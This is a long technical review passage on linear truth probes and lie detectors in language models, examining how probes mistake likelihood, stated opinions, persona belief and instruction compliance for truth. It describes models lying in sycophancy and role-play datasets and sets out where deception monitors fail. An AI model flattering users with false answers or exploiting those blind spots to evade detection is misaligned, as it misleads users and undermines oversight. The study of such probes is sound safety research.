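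In the simplest experiment, each pair of texts contained the same film review, labelled positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for all three methods. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" well, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

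A probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same score. The discussion under a companion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explains how a probe can use the word and still have a low loss. The probe scores 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative", but it leaves this combined feature if the model encodes it along a separate direction.

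Whether an answer is correct depends on both the answer and the review, since "positive" is right for a good review and "negative" for a bad one. Contrast pairs are suited to finding features that relate the answer to something else in the text, which may or may not be the review.

A more natural version replaced the odd words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review was followed by a randomly chosen view, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. One mention of her view was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice or whether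 the two words differ, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

To rule out simple word matching, another experiment left Alice's view unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and worked examples described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic. The effect did not appear in the instruction-trained T5, so the evidence that CCS can pick up an implied opinion is weaker than the evidence that it can pick up a stated one.

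Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, but this is weak evidence that the right answer was still present in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorising. The three-dimensional plots of the activations are better evidence because, with Alice's view included, they show two large groups divided by her opinion, each with smaller groups divided by the review.

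### Is truth one of a few prominent features?

Burns and colleagues argued that few features satisfy consistency and that truth is prominent enough to find. They never claimed that consistency defines truth. Taking the top principal component of the differences averaged 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% for CCS, and probes trained on one task often worked on others. In a 2022 companion essay, Burns accepted that several features may qualify, but suggested that researchers could list them and then identify which one represents the model's own knowledge. For example, on questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should favor neither answer, while one for the model's knowledge might favor one.

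Farquhar and colleagues expect many features other than a model's own knowledge to satisfy the consistency that CCS looks for. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and all of these can be consistent. They say in a companion post that they have no solid empirical evidence for this. They built a dataset of statements on which a political stance is associated with mistaken beliefs and tried to show that CCS would find those beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They would change their minds if someone showed, for instance, that models encode their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters they simulate.

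Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B. Probes that used the activation of the answer itself were 99% or 100% accurate on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, 87% and 93% accurate on two sets of reviews, and 54% accurate on the hardest dataset. Schouten and Bloem then removed one of the two CCS losses at a time on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss.

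So most of the method's success on these datasets came from the part least related to logic. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On clean contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. That supports the claim that truth is prominent, but it also means the probe can pick up a more prominent feature instead.

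Their alternative method ranks all directions by how consistent they are. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two halves of pair $i$ along some direction. The variance-difference version of the method looks for the unit-length direction that minimises

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

The sum is most negative when the two halves of each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The same calculation also gives a second-best direction at right angles to the first, then a third, and scores how strongly the pairs contrast along each. If one direction scores much higher than the others, the pairs probably isolate a single feature.

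On Amazon reviews, one direction clearly stood out. Two stood out on COPA, a dataset about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. Schouten and Bloem looked at the COPA examples with the most extreme values and found that the top direction mostly separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. It predicted the right answer only 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the second direction. This is roughly what one would expect from Burns's essay, a short list of directions that includes truth. But the researchers needed labels to discover that truth was second, and on some other datasets the numbers fell off gradually and gave no short list.

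In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods scored more than 10 percentage points lower when the mathematics problems included the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is…", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is a more prominent feature, but they did not measure prominence separately. Normalising the activations within clusters, a remedy designed for this problem, did not help much.

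Another test used real political statements, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy, except for ensembles that combined many principal components. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, so missing knowledge could explain some of this failure. But a user without labels would see confident answers whether or not the model knew.

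*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that doesn't use a probe. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions and school mathematics. Canavan and colleagues tested a related but less compute-intensive method, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back as examples. On the political statements, this method also followed political leaning. That is understandable, because a model can predict political labels from one another just as it can predict truth labels from one another.

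## Likely text, common belief and the expected answer as proxies

A language model learns by predicting text, so its activations almost certainly carry information about how probable a sentence is. True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. For example, people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan". A probe could therefore score well on a simple dataset by reading probability alone.

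Marks and Tegmark correlated the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each full statement with the statement's truth label. On affirmative statements, the correlation was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. On the negated versions, it was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. The sign changes because a true negated sentence usually pairs a word with something unrelated to it, as in "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", and people rarely write such sentences.

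These figures allow a rough estimate of how a probe would do if it read only log probability. Suppose that half of the statements are true, and that log probabilities follow a normal distribution with the same spread among true statements as among false ones. If the correlation is $r$, the two class averages differ by

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

within-class standard deviations, and the formula $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\text{SNR}/\sqrt{2})$ gives these results:

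| Statements | Correlation of log probability with truth | AUROC of a probe that reads only log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Negated, cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated, translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

A probe that reads only the probability of the text would look excellent on affirmative sentences and rank negated translations almost exactly backwards. Many of Marks and Tegmark's probes on LLaMA-2-70B transferred well to negated sentences, so those probes can't have been reading probability alone. A probe that fails on negated sentences could be reading probability, the association between two names, or both.

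Number comparisons provide a second check, because their truth is roughly uncorrelated with their probability. LLaMA-13B even gave "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Relying on probability would therefore do little to help a probe fit these sentences, yet probes fitted on them classified Spanish translations well.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes directly on text probability. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in the token the model ranked either first or 100th. One passage with an unlikely ending is "I have installed python 3.7 together". The passages make no factual claims, so the labels carry no information about truth. Probes trained to tell the two kinds of ending apart did better than chance on affirmative city sentences but generally did poorly, especially on negated sentences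 and number comparisons. Adding the likelihood direction to the model's activations had only a small and inconsistent effect on its answers.

This second result is weaker evidence because the probe reads the activation at the last token of each passage, which is also the surprising token. In "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." the surprising word comes before the full stop, and the full stop is unsurprising. A probe trained on the passages might only detect whether the current token is surprising, rather than how probable the whole sentence is. The negated sentences don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

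Haller and colleagues found that truth probes do worse on improbable text, and that negation left average perplexity unchanged. But a dataset's average perplexity doesn't show whether its true sentences are more probable than its false ones. Adding "not" to every sentence can reverse which group is more probable without changing the average.

### What negation leaves open

As explained earlier, negated sentences don't separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark also don't try to distinguish true statements from uncontroversial ones, verifiable ones, or ones that educated people believe. Readers can check every sentence about cities or translations in an atlas or a dictionary, so these datasets contain no unverifiable truths.

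A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *how well do truth probes generalise*, tested about 1,500 linear probes of Llama-2-13B-chat on popular misconceptions. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with answers that sound likely but are untrue. Among the probes that transferred well to other datasets, 94.6% appeared to measure something more than likelihood, although many did worse than a carefully worded prompt.

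The result is evidence against plain likelihood as the explanation, but weaker evidence against common belief. In the comments, the post's author and a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* agreed that negated sentences can separate truth from likelihood but not from what humans think. The post's author also doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what humans think. Some of TruthfulQA's labels are also questionable. For example, it marks answers to "Are you conscious?" as right or wrong.

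### Falsehoods that people used to believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses once-standard beliefs now known to be false. The researchers chose 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882 and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression probe on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to these sentences in Llama 3.3 70B.

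The probe's average score was +0.41 for statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. It was −1.10 for falsehoods that people of the period believed and −0.97 for falsehoods they rejected, so false statements did not score higher when people had once believed them.

That counts against the idea that the probe reads whether somebody believed a statement or asserted it in an older book. The probe could still be reading what people believe now, because modern readers reject the aether too. To separate truth from present-day belief, the experimenter would need statements that most people today get wrong.

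Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine between its direction and the truth probe's direction was −0.003, so the two were almost exactly perpendicular. They conclude that the model represents what a character would endorse and what is true as different properties.

The scores support this conclusion better than the angle does. As discussed in the section on fitting, the weights of a logistic regression probe needn't line up with any one feature, so perpendicular weights don't guarantee that the truth probe is unaffected by endorsement. It is also unclear whether the second probe reads endorsement. The instructions for the accepted falsehoods specified superseded scientific theories and mistaken medical beliefs, while those for the rejected ones included invented historical events, among other things.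 A probe could separate many of these sentences by the kind of claim they make.

Role-play slightly affected the truth probe's scores. When the model played a character, scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those it would have rejected. With a prompt describing the character, the difference at layer 56 was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. But the shift was small compared with the gap between true and false statements. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05.

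Some of the difference may come from historical context in general. In Llama at layer 30, 32 facts about the character produced a difference of 0.88, while 32 facts about other characters produced 0.67. This control is hard to interpret because the probe was near chance at that layer on true and false statements in a chat format. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where the probe worked well in that format, facts about the right character produced a difference of 1.18, and facts about other characters produced −0.27.

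Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. They trained it on plain facts, but the old beliefs are plausible falsehoods, and the probe may respond to a different property in them.

### Falsehoods told in character

Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the model might never have said them itself. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on falsehoods the models had produced. They used 15 personas whose views contradict established fact. Five exist in the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five come from fiction (such as a British wizard from *Harry Potter*), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). A short prompt like "You are a staunch flat-earther" set up each persona without telling the model which facts to deny.

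Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona. When asked whether the Moon landing took place on a film set, for instance, the assistant said the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it. The researchers kept a question only if the assistant answered correctly and the persona clearly answered incorrectly in all three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers.

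Most earlier probes did well when each answer was kept with the prompt that produced it. But in that test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe can get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. Jayabahu found a clear case of this in a control experiment, where probes separated honest from deceptive instructions even when the replies gave no value that could be right or wrong.

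Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. In this shared-persona test, the model reads a flat-earther's prompt followed by either the flat-earther's answer or the assistant's. The true answer is now out of character and presumably the less probable of the two. When each answer had its own prompt, the true answer was the more probable one in 83.1% of pairs.

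### Three ways to set truth against the expected answer

To find out what the probes were reading, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets. In each, the prompt gives a false answer an advantage that true answers usually have.

| Test | Items | What the prompt sets up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 200 | A quiz in which false answers have been winning points | "Yes", 11 is prime | "No" |
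| Persona belief | 200 | A character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | 400 | An instruction to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

In the likelihood test, sixteen earlier rounds lead the model to expect another false answer. The average log-likelihood was −0.001 for false answers and −4.38 for true ones, and the false answer was more likely in every pair. In the persona-belief test, the prompt lets the reply agree or disagree with Nora's view, so agreeing with her doesn't count as following an instruction. In the compliance test, half of the design requires round brackets and forbids square ones, and the other half does the reverse, so the shape of the bracket isn't a cue.

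The researchers ran eight earlier types of probe, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. These are the AUROCs of six of them on Llama 3.3 70B, along with those of a new probe described below:

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
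| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
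| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the third row has the most obvious flaw. Every sentence in its training data was true and only the instruction before each sentence varied, so the probe could not have learned to tell true from false from those data. Its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers had the same prompt.

On compliance, seven of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.17, so they nearly always ranked a false answer in the right brackets above a true answer in the wrong ones. The one high score, 0.956, came from a probe built from "Yes" and "No" answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?" The same probe had an AUROC of 0.196 with the answers' own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief, so its high compliance score doesn't count as a success.

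Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the low scores to developers training models to be honest. A dishonest statement then also breaks a rule, so the model may encode dishonesty together with rule-breaking in general. This seems less convincing for the probe in the first row, which was trained on bare statements with no instruction to obey or break. That probe may instead read something like "this text contains a mistake" and respond more strongly to the wrong brackets than to the wrong sum. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

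Nor does it fully separate compliance from likelihood. After an instruction to use square brackets, an opening round bracket is improbable, so the true answer is probably also the less likely one. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, however, since three of the probes in the table scored at least 0.98 on the likelihood test and failed on compliance. (The likelihood test may itself be a little easy, because the prompt states the correct answer before the model replies. A probe could do well by checking whether the reply matches it.)

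### Do these proxies explain the persona failures?

Von Klinski and colleagues argue that compliance and likelihood at least partly explain why probes fail in the shared-persona test. The drop in performance depends on what the prompt leads the model to say. When both answers followed the helpful-assistant prompt instead of the persona prompt, the average AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.798, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The researchers used this comparison to rule out a simpler explanation, that probes do badly whenever someone inserts an answer the model wouldn't have given.

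But the compliance test poorly predicts how a probe will do on personas. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the lowest compliance score on Llama, 0.032, but the highest shared-persona score of any earlier probe, 0.901. Following a format and staying in character may be different properties inside the model. Or the probe may respond to both truth and compliance, mainly to truth in ordinary sentences and mainly to compliance in answers that consist of a number and two brackets.

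The same training data can also produce very different probes in different models:

| Training data | Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | Shared persona | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| | Persona belief | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| | Compliance | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | Shared persona | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
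| | Persona belief | 0.993 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| | Compliance | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | Shared persona | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| | Persona belief | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Compliance | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| New probe | Shared persona | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| | Persona belief | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | Compliance | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

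A probe trained on statements in a chat ranked Nora's false belief above the truth every time in Gemma 3, while a probe trained the same way in Gemma 4 ranked the truth higher every time. This fits the earlier argument that the labels alone don't determine which property a probe reads. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence about a probe built the same way on another.

The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 gave the strangest result. Its AUROCs were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests, and 1.000 when each answer kept its own prompt, but 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Von Klinski and colleagues say further confounders probably remain to be found.

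The way this probe works suggests a possible explanation, though nobody has tested it. In *Did You Lie?*, which introduced the probe, the experimenter waits for the model's answer, asks whether it has just lied, allows only a one-word reply, and reads the activation at that "yes" or "no". A committed flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying by their own standards. If the model answers the follow-up question in character, the probe would classify the true answer as a lie. The persona-belief test might miss this, because it only describes Nora's view and leaves her free to contradict it.

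Rewording the follow-up question might not help. *Did You Lie?* also tested two alternatives, asking whether the model had been honest and whether its answer was truthful. Across a collection of deception tests, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each alternative. But all three questions leave it unclear whether the assistant or the character should answer.

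### Training on instructions to answer wrongly

The new probe uses the same kind of simple facts as the earlier statement probes: city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. A third of its training examples are affirmative statements and a third are negated ones, all following the request "Please state a fact". In the remaining third, the prompt requires the wrong answer to a question. For example, the prompt says to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as honest.

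In these added examples, the false answer follows the instruction and gets over 99% of the probability that the model divides between the two replies, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. In the other two-thirds of the dataset, the prompt asks for a fact, so truth and compliance agree.

Across the training set, truth and compliance still have a correlation of about $\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. In the two-feature model from the section on fitting, a difference-in-means probe trained on this mixture would rank the conflicting examples backwards if the probed model encoded compliance more than $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as strongly as truth. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can learn from exceptions when there are plenty of them, and the conflicting examples make up a third of this data.

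The three perfect scores on Llama are less impressive than they look. The researchers had identified compliance and likelihood as problems, designed training examples in which truth conflicted with them, and then tested the probe on data with the same conflicts. They say that its success there "should not come as a big surprise". The persona-belief score is a little more informative, because no training example mentions anyone's beliefs. But four of the earlier probes also scored at least 0.99 on that test, so it wasn't difficult on Llama.

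The shared-persona score of 0.976 is better evidence. The probe was trained on a few fixed templates with no personas, then tested on free-form sentences about astrology, disease and history. The test isn't fully independent of the design, because it also sets truth against compliance and likelihood, but it shows that the benefit carried over to a new kind of instruction and a new kind of answer.

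An ablation study, in which the researchers added one change at a time, helps to show where the improvement came from:

| Version, on Llama 3.3 70B | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the final token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| With chat formatting added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With forced wrong answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

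On Llama, most of the gain on personas came from reading a different token. The added examples raised the score by a further 0.09, but they accounted for all of the success on compliance. They seem to matter more in the Gemma models. On Gemma 4, a probe trained on statements in a chat had a shared-persona AUROC of 0.215, against 0.988 for the new probe. On Gemma 3, though, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt did slightly better than the new probe (0.934 against 0.900).

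Fictional personas were the hardest. On Llama, the new probe's shared-persona AUROC was 0.892 for the British wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, compared with 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, the wizard's score fell to 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. The questions may also be ambiguous. The answer to "Is a winged horse a living animal?" depends on whether the question is about our world or the wizard's, which the wording leaves open.

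### Whose belief should the probe follow?

A model playing a flat-earther says something false when it claims the Earth is flat, but whether it has lied depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the model's "default belief" as a lie, even if the answer matches the persona's view. The default belief is the stance the helpful assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They justify this definition on practical grounds, since users see the same false content regardless of why the model produced it.

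Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, made the opposite choice. They tested two existing deception probes, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. Their prompts led the model to say false things without intent to mislead. Some asked for sarcasm or for "wrong answers only", some gave the model a persona such as a medieval peasant, and others had it rehearse or translate a deceptive line. They labelled all the replies honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive.

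A medieval physician's false claim about bloodletting therefore counts as a lie in one study, while a medieval peasant's mistake counts as an honest reply in the other. A probe that flags both would pass the first test and fail the second. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition suits someone who wants to catch false medical advice. It would give many false alarms to someone who wants to know whether a model is trying to mislead its user, particularly on a service where people write fiction.

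Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to test for knowledge that the model has but contradicts, so on every question they kept, the true answer is also the one the assistant would usually give. A probe that read only the assistant's usual answer would get a perfect score on the persona test, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a probe reads truth.

That probe might make a good lie detector, since it would detect when the model departed from its default belief. It would be useless for correcting the assistant's own errors, because it would score a confident mistake as true. The discarded questions could distinguish a probe that reads default belief from one that reads truth. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time, a probe that reads its default belief should score that answer above the correct one. A probe that ranked the correct answer higher would have to be reading something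 else, which is possible only if the model encodes the right answer somewhere but consistently fails to give it.

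## Whether poor transfer means there is no general truth representation

A truth probe's failure on a new dataset does not by itself show that the model has no general representation of truth, because the probe's direction depends on its training data as well as on the model. As explained in the section on fitting, a probe can mix a general truth feature with a proxy and then fail on other data, even though the truth feature is still present there.

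### Three explanations and what they predict

The three explanations from Marks and Tegmark, introduced in the section on fitting, were that the model has only correlated features, that it has separate truth features for different kinds of statement, or that it has a general truth feature alongside correlated ones. They lead to different expectations:

| | Training on one dataset | Training on several pooled datasets | Adding the direction to the activations |
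|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated features only | Works elsewhere if the same feature still matches truth, and reverses if the match is reversed | Works on a new dataset only if it shares a feature with the pool | Affects the model's true/false judgements only where it relies on that feature |
| Separate truth features | Works on the same kind of statement and is near chance on others | Works on the kinds in the pool and is near chance on new kinds | Affects judgements only about the kinds in the training data |
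| General truth feature plus correlated ones | Depends on how strong the correlated features are and whether their match reverses | Improves on new kinds too, as the correlated features cancel out | Affects judgements about every kind |

Separate truth features alone would not explain the reversals on negated sentences, because they predict scores near chance there.

Marks and Tegmark reject the first explanation because it would need a non-truth feature that matches truth on all their datasets and also affects how the model judges statements. However, common belief could be such a feature, so their argument works against a collection of narrow features but not against one broad proxy.

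They also shifted the model's activations while it judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-13B, the difference-in-means direction from city sentences scored 0.72, and adding negated city sentences to the training data raised this to 0.95. They see this as support for the third explanation. The increase does count against separate truth features for affirmative and negated sentences, because a feature for negated sentences shouldn't help with affirmative translations. But in the two-feature model, both directions contain the same amount of the truth feature ($2au$), so the third explanation predicts an increase only if the association feature was reducing the effect.

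### Probes that predict whether the model will be right

The most pessimistic results come from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A model answered each question, a second model judged the answer against a reference, and a logistic regression probe learned to predict that judgment from the activation at the end of the answer.

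In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets. The cosine similarity between two probe directions was usually below 0.5, though above 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A probe trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

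"Orthogonal" is an overstatement. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be a considerable overlap.

Two of the supporting arguments are also weak. Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. They infer that the directions barely overlap, since overlapping directions would interfere, but seven copies of the same direction would also add up to a good probe. They also found that no weighted sum of the other six directions matched the probe trained on the target dataset. All three explanations predict this, because the target's own probe can use features that match truth only on that dataset.

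A more basic problem is that these probes classify the model's own answers, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes classify statements supplied by the experimenter. When a model gives a wrong answer by mistake, it presumably doesn't represent that answer as false. A probe that predicts such mistakes is more likely to read signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar name in a trivia question or a long calculation in a mathematics problem. These signs would differ between tasks even if the model had a perfectly general truth feature. So the results are good evidence against a universal detector of the model's errors, but only weak evidence against a general truth feature.

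Transfer can also fail because the model hasn't computed the answer by the layer the probe reads. Poulis and colleagues compared sentences that need one or two facts with arithmetic and counting problems, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes could separate true from false by the early or middle layers for the simple facts, but only at much later layers for arithmetic and counting over longer lists. A probe fixed at a middle layer could therefore work on facts and fail on arithmetic, whichever of the three explanations is right.

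### Adding more datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help probes transfer to new datasets. They trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, whose task types were missing from the training data.

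| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% |
| Difference-in-means probe | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% |

The number of datasets mattered much more than their size. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes sense if the main obstacle is proxies that differ between datasets, because more examples from the same dataset don't weaken its proxies.

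However, pooling can't remove a proxy that the datasets share. For many of the text-generation datasets, Liu and colleagues took the true answers from the original data and had GPT-4 write the false ones, so "written by GPT-4" may match "false" across several datasets. When examples from XSum, a test dataset of news summaries, were added to the training data along with examples from the other test datasets, the logistic regression probe's accuracy on XSum rose from 64% to 90%, so some strong cue must be specific to that kind of data. But authorship can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-in-means probe did best on SciQ (82.6%), a set of science questions that comes with its own wrong answers.

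*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on five datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others, and joint training raised these to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

A direction fitted to a few simple datasets can transfer to new statements when those are also simple. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a single direction fitted to Qwen3-32B on sentences about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations. The direction was applied unchanged in 15 models, including fine-tuned versions, and had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 held-out statements. But the median detection rate was only 50% at a cut-off with a 1% false-positive rate.

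Bao and colleagues tested a larger shift, from simple statements to question answering. They trained probes on affirmative and negated sentences about six topics and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. Their best probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that some useful information transferred, since the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

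On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. That would be surprising if each probe found only features specific to its own dataset, but the result doesn't rule out a broad proxy, such as whether an answer is closely associated with the words in the question. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief.

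### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They collected five kinds of true and false statement:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
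- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which the model says whether an action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The main experiments used logistic regression on layer 33 activations from Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

They also built two datasets of lies. For the sycophancy dataset, they asked the model a science or mathematics question to find out its usual answer. They then asked it again, adding a biography in which the user claims to be an expert and states an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie is paired with an honest reply to the same question and biography, except that the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement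 alone can't distinguish lies from honest replies.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, Azaria and Mitchell's statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects a falsehood, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both datasets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the data, including three earlier tests of deception, did well on every dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset fails to find them.

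The labels make this conclusion doubtful. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that read literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, because it would score every "lie" above every "honest" statement. No probe that reads only literal truth can do well on both that dataset and ordinary facts, so the joint probe must be reading something else. It may be reading whether the reply complies with the request. The ordinary statements follow the request "Please tell me a fact", which a true statement satisfies and a false one doesn't. After the instruction to play a dishonest person, the false statement is the one that complies. Compliance would match the labels in both settings, though it wouldn't help with sycophancy. The joint probe may combine compliance with other features, or it may read a more abstract kind of honesty.

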